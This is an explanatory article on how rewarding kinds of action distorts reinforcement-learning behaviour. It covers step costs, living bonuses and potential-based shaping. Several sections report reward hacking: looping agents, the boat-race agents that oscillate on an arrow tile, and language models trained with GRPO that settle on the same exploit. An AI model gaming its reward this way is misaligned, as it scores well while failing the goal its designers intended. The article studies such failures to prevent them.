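# Preferences over action types in reinforcement learning: how rewarding kinds of action distorts behaviour

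## Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that came before a high reward. Designers can base the reward on what the agent achieves, on the kind of action it takes, or on a mixture of the two, and their choice affects how the agent learns to behave.

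Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a charger ten cells to its right. One designer gives it 1 point for every step to the right. Another gives it 10 points for reaching the charger and nothing before that. If the corridor is empty, a robot that drives straight to the charger earns 10 points under either scheme, so an observer couldn't tell which reward it was trained on. Suppose instead that a barrier blocks the corridor six cells along, and a side passage around it opens at the third cell. A robot that turns into the passage straight away still takes ten steps to the right. A clumsier robot that drives up to the barrier, backs up three cells and then takes the passage makes thirteen. Both robots earn 10 points under the arrival reward, but under the step reward the clumsier robot earns 13 and the other earns 10.

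In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used something close to the step reward in a test for learning agents built from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. The running total of reward is proportional to the character's horizontal distance from the start, so moving right adds to it and moving left subtracts from it. Reaching the end of a level is worth 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Yet some levels require long stretches of backtracking. In one, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through a detour before the total climbs past its earlier peak. The Sonic reward is milder than the corridor robot's because a step left cancels a step right, so pacing to and fro adds nothing to the total. It shares this property with potential-based rewards, which provably leave the best behaviour unchanged.

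### States, returns and the three forms of reward

A state is a description of the world at one moment, which for the corridor robot is just the cell it stands in. An action is a move available there. The policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to end is an episode or rollout, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. As OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, explains, the sum often includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward the later it comes:

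$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the 10 points for arriving on the tenth step contribute 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, to the return, while single points for each of ten steps to the right add up to about 6.5. With γ = 1, both come to 10. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and discounting can give two rewards with the same total different returns. Many algorithms also use the advantage of an action, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it minus the average return it can expect from that state under its current policy. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

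A reward function can take three forms. R(s) depends only on the state, such as 10 points for being in the charger's cell. R(s,a) depends on the state and the action, such as 1 point for the command "right". R(s,a,s′) also depends on the next state, such as 1 point if the command "right" moves the robot one cell over. The last two examples give the same reward until the robot reaches a wall, where a robot rewarded for the command keeps getting points for pushing against it.

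The notation does not by itself distinguish rewards for actions from rewards for outcomes. A designer can write the arrival reward as R(s,a,s′), giving it whenever s′ is the charger's cell, and can reward an action through R(s) if the state includes a record of the last command. None of the three forms can depend on history that the state leaves out. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks therefore have no reward function. Its simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. A reward function can favour "right", but it cannot make the four constant policies (always left, always right, always up, always down) tie for best and beat every other policy.

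A smaller example of theirs shows why such tasks fail. Suppose an agent passes through two states with two actions in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. If "first action, then second" and "second action, then first" are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action twice is also optimal. Designers can get around the limit by adding memory to the state. Nichol and colleagues did something like this by rewarding their learning agents only for getting further right than before in the episode, which requires a record of the furthest point so far.

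### What an action preference is

An action type is a category of actions that a reward treats alike, such as "move right", "call a tool" or "refuse". An action preference is the reward's tendency to score an action type up or down when the outcome stays the same. For an action type k and an outcome o, it is the difference

$$\Delta_k(o) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid k, o] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{not } k, o]$$

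Suppose two rollouts solve the same arithmetic problem correctly, but only one uses a calculator. If both receive a reward of 1, the reward's preference for calling the calculator is zero. If the rollout with the calculator receives 1.1 instead, the preference is +0.1. An outcome reward depends only on the result, so its preference for every action type is zero.

The definition depends on what counts as the outcome. If the charge left in the robot's battery matters, a deduction for each step may simply account for the electricity used, and it would be an action preference only if the battery were left out of the outcome. The distinction is even less clear with language models, because a refusal is both what the model does and the result the user gets. The comparison then has to include some result outside the text, such as whether anyone comes to harm.

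An agent can take an action nearly all the time because the action works, even if the reward does not favour that action in itself. In *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment*, Bhonker, Rozenberg and Hubara (2016) trained an agent on *Super Mario* with no bonus for direction. To their surprise, it learned to reach the right-hand end of the level, because the coins and enemies that earned points tended to appear to the right of the character. They later added a bonus for the character's position, which rewarded moving right directly. An observer would have seen much the same rightward run in both cases, but only the second reward included an action preference.

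A habit of this kind can also persist where it no longer works. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game that gives reward only for reaching a coin. The coin always lay at the far right of the training levels, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, agents ran past it to the end of the level. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained such an agent on 100,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a scripted agent that only cycled through moves to the right. The trained agents had learned to prefer moving right, although nothing in the reward favoured that direction. Conversely, an action preference in the reward may never show in behaviour. For example, a reward of 0.01 for each step to the left may have no visible effect on a robot that earns 10 points for arriving in a short episode.

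### How reinforcement trains a language model

For language models, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual set-up more coarsely, with the whole response as one action that earns one reward and ends the episode. If the only reward comes at the end and γ = 1, the return from every token onward equals that reward, so both descriptions give the same return. But action types like "refuse" or "write at length" fit only the coarser description, because a single token can't be a refusal or a long response.

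For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer or runs the tests. For most other requests no such checker exists, and developers train a reward model. People look at two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, then learns scores whose differences predict those choices, under a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

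$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by 1 point, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by 2 points, about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The formula also doesn't separate the reasons for a choice, so accuracy, tone and length are all combined in one score.

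The simplest way to update the policy is to raise the probability of every token in a response in proportion to the response's reward. This gives noisy updates, so most methods use advantages instead. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the dominant algorithm for this job, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from each point in the text. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted. PPO also limits each update. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and stops pushing the token further once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 gets no further push upward beyond 0.12 if its advantage is positive, and no further push downward below 0.08 if its advantage is negative.

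The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. It also has a hard job, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the predictions have to be right at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a value model. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, 64 in that paper's experiments, and the algorithm scores each one against the others:

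$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response i receives the same advantage. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes each token of the two correct responses more likely and each token of the two wrong ones less likely. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to PPO's clipping rule, notes in general terms that the figures depend on which standard deviation the software computes. If the software divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the group size, the advantages here are about ±0.87.

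Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small action preference push the policy as hard as correctness does. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and the reward adds 0.1 for calling a tool, which two of them did. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The preference is a tenth the size of the outcome reward, but it has the same effect as correctness did because nothing else varies in this group. Without the 0.1, all four advantages would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

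Both PPO and GRPO usually come with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement began. A coefficient β sets its strength. In PPO the penalty goes into the reward token by token:

$$r_t = r_{\text{model}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

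At β = 0.04, a token to which the policy gives probability 0.4 and the reference model 0.1 receives a penalty of about 0.055. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the advantages and adds it separately to the training objective. PPO's version is a kind of action preference by the definition above, because the penalty on a token depends on how unusual that token was for the reference model, regardless of how the response turns out. It favours what the reference model already did often, including refusals and long answers. Some developers now leave the penalty out, and Wang and colleagues list the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral among the examples.

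### Where action preferences come from

Designers write many action preferences into the reward function. Bhonker and colleagues added the *Super Mario* bonus for progress to the right because training without it took much longer than on other games. The bonus gave the agent something to learn from before it had ever finished a level. This preference is at least visible, since it appears in the reward function with an explicit value.

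Preferences that come from human judgments are harder to see because nobody chose to reward them. Lambert counts length bias among the unexpected difficulties of training on human feedback. If people usually pick the longer of two answers, a reward model predicts their choices better by giving longer answers higher scores, and it will do this even if people chose those answers for the extra facts in them.

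The training algorithm can also produce a preference through the way it averages. GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length, and *OR Else* credits Dr. GRPO, a later variant of the algorithm, with identifying an optimization bias that can favour longer responses. This stretches the definition, since the preference lies in the weight the algorithm gives to a reward and not in the reward itself. Someone who inspected only a checker that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones would miss the preference, because the checker's scores don't depend on length.

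## How a reward for one kind of action changes the best policy

An action preference changes a policy's return by an amount that depends on how often the policy takes the action. Suppose a designer starts with some reward and adds a bonus b_k to every action of type k, with a negative b_k for a penalty. The bonus doesn't change how the world responds to the agent, so a given policy still produces the same actions with the same probabilities. Since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, the new return splits into the old return and a term for each action type:

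$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_k b_k N_k(\pi), \qquad N_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}[a_t \text{ is of type } k]\Big]$$

J(π) is the original return of policy π. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the action at step t is of type k and 0 otherwise, so N_k(π) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes an action of type k. With γ = 1 this is the average count, and with a smaller γ later actions count for less.

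Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the whole return as the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the discounted number of visits to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the full set of these counts the "occupancy measure".

### When one policy overtakes another

Suppose a robot can reach its destination by two routes. The short route returns 6 and includes two left moves, while the long route returns 2 and includes none. If the designer adds a penalty p for each left move, the short route returns 6 − 2p and the long route still returns 2. They tie at p = 2, and above that the best policy takes the long way. In general, policy 2 overtakes policy 1 when

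$$p\,(N_1 - N_2) > J_1 - J_2$$

The left side is the total penalty for policy 1's extra left moves, and the right side is its lead under the original reward. At p = 3, switching to the long route raises the robot's return from 0 to 2 but lowers its return under the original reward from 6 to 2. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as a training update with this pattern, one that raises the return the agent observes and lowers the return the designer intended.

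Other available policies can change the switching point. If a third route returns 5 with one left move, it beats the short route once p exceeds 1, and the long route becomes best only when p exceeds 3. A larger penalty can never make the best policy use more left moves, however many routes there are. To prove this, let A be the best policy at penalty p and B the best at a larger penalty q. Then J_A − pN_A is at least J_B − pN_B, and J_B − qN_B is at least J_A − qN_A. Adding the two inequalities gives (q − p)(N_A − N_B) ≥ 0, so B uses no more left moves than A. The first inequality then implies that B's original return is no higher than A's. The argument does not determine what the agent does instead of moving left.

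Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that if the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. An action preference that changes the ranking therefore nearly always creates some pair of policies that the old and new rewards rank in opposite order. But the theorem shows only that such a pair exists. Training may never come near it, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative.

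### Loops and frequent small bonuses

A bonus can reward an agent for undoing its own progress. Suppose the corridor robot loses 1 point for every step and earns a bonus b for every step to the right. A step right followed by a step left returns it to where it started with a net reward of b − 2, which is positive when b exceeds 2. With γ = 1 and no time limit, the robot can repeat this round trip forever and collect more than any finite reward for reaching the charger.

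Discounting limits the gain from shuttling but may not remove the problem. Suppose b = 2.5, γ = 0.99 and a charger ten cells away gives 10 points. Driving straight there returns about 23.5, while driving nine cells and then shuttling next to the charger forever returns about 35.2. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a soccer robot with a bonus for reaching the ball, which may "vibrate" against it and never try to score. A bicycle rewarded for balancing may ride in circles for a similar reason.

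The size of a per-step bonus is a poor guide to its effect, because the bonus accumulates. Without discounting, a bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to 20 over 2,000 steps, which is twice a reward of 10 for arriving. In an endless task with discount factor γ, a bonus b on every step is worth b/(1 − γ), which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and 1,000b at γ = 0.999. Changing only the discount factor can therefore change which policy is best.

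A penalty on a frequent action can also make failure the best outcome. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a policy that decides at each step whether to call a simulator. To discourage calls, the policy receives a reward of −1 for each call and 0 otherwise. Under that reward alone, a policy that never calls the simulator gets the highest possible return, zero, even if it never finishes the task. The paper fixes this by adding a reward of −(L − l) − 1 for failed episodes, where L is the maximum number of calls and l is the number already made. Every failed episode then has a total return of −L − 1, which is lower than the −L for a success that uses every call. More generally, a penalty can't make failure the best choice if success is worth more than the penalty times the maximum number of times the action can be taken.

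### The same reward for every step

Designers often give every step the same reward c, whichever action the agent takes. A negative c is called a step cost and encourages the agent to finish quickly. A positive c is called a living bonus or survival bonus. If every episode lasts T steps and γ = 1, the constant adds cT to the return of every policy, so it does not change their ranking. The ranking is also unchanged in an endless task with discounting, where the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every return.

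This no longer holds when the agent can end the episode, because the reward after the end is zero. A step cost then encourages the agent to end the episode, and a living bonus encourages it to continue. Suppose a goal worth +1 is seven steps away and a pit worth −1 is two steps away, and either one ends the episode. With a step cost of c, the goal returns 1 − 7c and the pit returns −1 − 2c, so the pit is better once c exceeds 0.4. At c = 0.5, the goal returns −2.5 and the pit −2. At c = 0.2, the goal's return is also negative, at −0.4, but the goal is still better because the pit returns −1.4.

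The same effect appears in a pendulum task where the reward lies between −16.27 and 0 at every step, so a controller that takes time to swing the pendulum up and balance it accumulates a large negative total. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2023) points out that a controller that applies no force can score better if the software stops unpromising trials early. Adding 16.28 to the reward at each step makes every reward positive and removes the incentive to stop. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends either a living bonus or a penalty for early termination, and argues that the danger had received too little attention in earlier work. In the pit example, lowering the pit's value from −1 to −4 would raise the critical step cost from 0.4 to 1.

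The constant can also be wrong without anyone having chosen it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards learned from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips' total rewards. Only the difference between the totals matters, so if both clips have the same length, the choices contain no information about a constant added to every step. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, a learned reward of +1 per step would fit people's choices equally well, but the best policy under it would avoid the goal. In grid worlds where the episode could end, Knox and colleagues found that the usual method performed catastrophically unless they corrected for this. The problem doesn't arise for a language model when the whole response counts as one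 action, because every episode then has one step.

### Russell and Norvig's grid world

The standard textbook example is in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010). It uses a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every square other than the exits gives the same reward R, and there is no discounting.

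| Reward per step, R | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into −1, however long this takes |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Six other policies are best for values of R in the gaps. The book's main example uses one of these values, −0.04, and the agent takes a long detour around the blocked square to avoid passing the −1 exit.

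The count identity explains the pattern. For a policy that eventually leaves the grid, the return is the probability of reaching +1, minus the probability of reaching −1, plus R times the expected number of steps. So as R rises, the expected number of steps under the best policy never falls. The best policy for R just below zero looks odd because in the square to the left of the −1 exit, the agent pushes left into the blocked square. This way it can't slip right into the exit, and each attempt has a 0.2 probability of moving it up or down out of the square. Leaving takes five attempts on average. At R = −0.02, five attempts lower the return by 0.1, whereas ending in the −1 exit instead of the +1 exit lowers it by 2.

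### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert without a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the software usually gives zero reward after an episode ends. The first formula therefore includes a bonus for each step the episode continues, and the second includes a penalty, whatever the expert did.

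A three-state example illustrates the survival bias. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back earns almost nothing because the expert never took it, but the agent collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has the higher return only if that step earns less than about 2% of what the final step earns. With a fully trained discriminator, it earns about 63%, so the loop has the higher return.

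Experiments by Kostrikov and colleagues suggest that the bias can produce much of the performance that researchers might credit to imitation. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gives the agent a constant positive reward of about 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. The positive formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. The arm learned the task when they treated the time after the episode's end as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it.

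The remedy works less well when an episode can end well or badly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested agents in a grid world where opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. A constant negative reward, with no demonstrations, led the agent to open the nearest door, which was red about a quarter of the time. Agents succeeded in 26% of trials with the paper's version of the *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* remedy, and in 97% with a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative.

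That comparison covers three training runs per method, and every task required the agent to finish something. Jena and colleagues justify the mixed reward by assuming a perfect discriminator that gives equal and opposite rewards for right and wrong actions. Kostrikov and colleagues had observed that the same formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the discriminator easily tells a beginner from an expert. Agents then tend to end episodes early, which is harmful in tasks where they need to survive.

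A biased method can score well if its bias happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a pair of tasks to detect such bias. The agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode, and every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

### A shifted optimum or blocked exploration

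The switching condition identifies the best policy, but training may not find it. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 0.1 each time it pulls a lever, and a successful pull opens a door to a reward of 1. At first the robot succeeds once in 20 attempts, so a pull yields 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average, and training makes pulling less likely. With practice, the robot would succeed 90% of the time and average 0.8 per pull. The best policy includes pulling the lever with or without the penalty, but the penalty stops the robot from practising long enough to learn this.

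In the benchmark Continuous Mountain Car, an underpowered car in a valley must rock back and forth to reach a hilltop. The reward is 100 for reaching the top minus the sum of the squared forces the car applies, according to the documentation, *MountainCarContinuous v0*. Until the car first reaches the top, pushing only loses points, which is why *GEP-PG* (2018) calls the reward deceptive. In experiments in *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), a standard network got stuck if it missed the goal in the first several episodes. In a few runs it reached the goal by accident, learned quickly and then scored more than 90. Standing still scores only 0, so the penalty had not changed which behaviour was best.

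Living bonuses can block exploration too. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained a simulated humanoid that earned 5 points for each step it didn't fall. Their method found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps and earned nearly 5,000 points. When they removed the bonus during training, the method found policies that moved and scored up to 11,600 under the original reward, with the bonus included. Standing still was never the best policy, but an agent learning to walk falls often at first, and each early fall lost it the bonus for the remaining steps. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describes the same problem and fix.

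Removing the bonus can make the policy worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, leaving the bonus out of the score when evaluating the trained policies. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never stepped. Designers still use such bonuses. For example, *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, includes a constant reward per step to discourage early termination.

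Shifting every reward by a constant can affect learning even when it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Many algorithms use a network that predicts the return of each action, and its predictions often start near zero. If a designer subtracts a constant so that all rewards are negative, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores more. Adding a constant has the opposite effect. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that such a shift is equivalent to starting the network from different predictions. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that in tasks that never end, standard methods perform much worse after a shift, while methods that subtract the average reward are unaffected.

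A designer can often tell the two problems apart by scoring the desired behaviour under the full reward, including bonuses and penalties. The behaviour can come from a human demonstration or from an agent trained without the bonus. If it scores higher than the learned policy, as in Mountain Car, where it scores 90 against 0, training has failed to find a better policy. Demonstrations, more exploration or introducing the penalty later may help, although a third, unwanted policy could still score higher than both. If the desired behaviour scores lower, as reaching the goal does compared with entering the pit at a penalty of 0.5 per step, the reward itself favours the wrong policy, and more exploration would only help the agent find the pit sooner.

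## Potential-based shaping: when a reward for actions does no harm

An extra reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every policy collects the same total of it. A fixed bonus for an action seldom meets this condition, because the total depends on how often a policy takes the action. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of extra rewards that do meet it. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

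$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential works like height on a map. A walker who returns to the start has climbed as far as they have descended, whichever path they took. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F does not change the optimal policies. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

### Why the extra reward cancels

Over three steps, the extra reward adds up to

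$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change this amount because it depends only on the starting state. If Φ(s₀) is 4, two policies that return 10 and 7 without shaping return 6 and 3 with it, so the first still leads by 3.

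*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives a proof that works one state at a time. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Adding F lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. It also lowers every policy's value in that state by Φ(s), so a policy whose return is within 0.5 of the best under the shaped reward is also within 0.5 of the best under the original one.

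With γ = 1, a designer can test an extra reward by adding it up around loops. Parr's condition is that every loop must sum to zero. If this holds and the agent can get from any state to any other, a potential exists. The designer can pick a reference state and let Φ(s) be the total extra reward collected from there to s. Every route gives the same total, because any two routes, each followed by the same way back, form loops that sum to zero.

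The loop test isn't enough when the agent can't undo its moves. A robot on one-way tracks never completes a loop, yet a bonus for left turns can still change which of two tracks to the exit is best. In that case the designer also has to check that all routes between the same two states earn the same extra reward.

Discounting also complicates the test, because a single loop can then earn a nonzero shaping reward. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to a charger and γ = 0.99. A robot that waits ten cells away earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 if it waits forever. Driving to the charger also earns a discounted total of 10, so waiting gives the robot no advantage.

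### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, the potential form is necessary to guarantee that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. As Parr explains, every extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. In the earlier example of a short and a long route, a penalty of 1 per left move was not potential-based, but the short route remained the best.

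*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several useful shaping rewards that aren't potential-based, and notes that some readers take the necessity result to mean there are none. The potential form has the advantage that its guarantee requires no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

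### The bicycle and the boat race

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

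Klassen reduces the problem to a loop like the corridor robot's. Every step carries a penalty of 1 point, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, so a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point. If the bonus is replaced by a potential that rises by 3 per cell towards the goal, the step back loses the 3 points that the step forward earned. The round trip then loses 2 points, the same as it would without any bonus.

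*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race with a loop of the same kind. The agent steers a boat around a small square track on which four arrow tiles alternate with four plain ones. It loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile clockwise. The researchers also kept a hidden score, clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, to measure what they wanted. A boat doing laps enters an arrow tile on every second step, but so does a boat that moves on and off a single arrow tile. Both earn a net 1 point every two steps, or about 50 in a 100-step episode.

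The reward therefore gives the same total for cheating and racing. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to cheat by moving back and forth instead of completing the race. Agents trained with PPO also find the exploit unaided, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026).

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the race with 50 steps per episode and no description of the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with a reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop, even though its reasoning described the oscillation. Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and models of every size settled on the back-and-forth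 exploit. The two largest reached a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to limited exploration, because the models found the exploit immediately and never sampled a full lap. But laps earned about 24 points and the exploit about 22, so even with perfect exploration, training would have favoured laps only weakly.

Leike and colleagues note that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based. This explains the exploit but doesn't show how to fix it, because a lap is also a loop, and a potential that depends only on the boat's position would earn the boat nothing for a full lap. A better fix is to deduct 3 points whenever the boat leaves an arrow tile the way it came. Moving back and forth then loses 2 points per round trip, while a lap still earns 12 − 8 = 4. The designer can use the loop test to find loops that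 earn a reward, but still has to decide which of them the agent should repeat.

### Rewarding a direction of movement

Suppose a designer gives the corridor robot c points for each step to the right and deducts c for each step to the left. If γ = 1 and every move succeeds, this is the potential-based reward for Φ = cx, where x is the robot's cell number. A robot that goes straight to a charger ten cells to the right earns 10c. The clumsy robot from the opening example, which takes thirteen steps right and three left, also earns 10c.

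The equivalence breaks if the robot is rewarded for the command rather than the movement and can reach a wall. Commanding a move right into the wall leaves x, and therefore the potential, unchanged, but the robot still earns c at each step. Over an endless episode this adds up to c/(1 − γ), or 100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Shuttling between two cells earns c − γc + γ²c − …, which is c/(1 + γ), or about 0.50. The table compares several schemes for these values of c and γ. In it, x is counted from the robot's starting cell, and the shuttling robot moves right first.

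| Extra reward | Pressing right against a wall forever | Shuttling forever |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for the command "right", −1 for "left" | 100 | 0.50 |
| +1 for the command "right", nothing for "left" | 100 | 50.25 |
| +1 for moving a cell right, −1 for moving a cell left | 0 | 0.50 |
| γx′ − x | 0 | 0 |

A one-sided reward of c for moving right is the sum of two rewards. One gives c/2 for each step right and −c/2 for each step left, which is harmless under the conditions above. The other gives c/2 for every horizontal step in either direction, which rewards shuttling back and forth. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a one-sided reward on a 20 by 20 grid. The goal was in the bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 point for every command "right" or "down". Its performance got worse as training went on, because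 it learned to go round in a cycle and stopped pursuing the goal. They note that the potential Φ = x + y would also guide an agent to that corner.

The third scheme in the table is still not quite neutral, because it omits the discount factor from the potential formula, as Parr mentions designers sometimes do. This in effect adds a reward of about (1 − γ)Φ for each step the agent spends in a state, so it favours time spent in states with high potential. A robot that drives ten cells right and ten cells back gains about 0.91 points from the trip at γ = 0.99, but would gain nothing at γ = 1.

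Slipping causes a problem only if some places are more slippery than others. If every move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, a reward of c for each command to go right and −c for each command to go left equals the average change in a potential of 1.25cx. But suppose there are two lanes, one dry and one so icy that only one move in five succeeds. The robot needs an average of 5 commands to advance one cell on ice and 1.25 on dry floor. If it goes right along the icy lane and returns along the dry one, it gains an average of 5c − 1.25c = 3.75c per cell. Basing the reward on the robot's actual change in position removes the problem, because the changes in potential then cancel over a round trip, however slippery the floor is.

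### Where an episode ends

When an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. It can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first, although it is worth less, for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.10).

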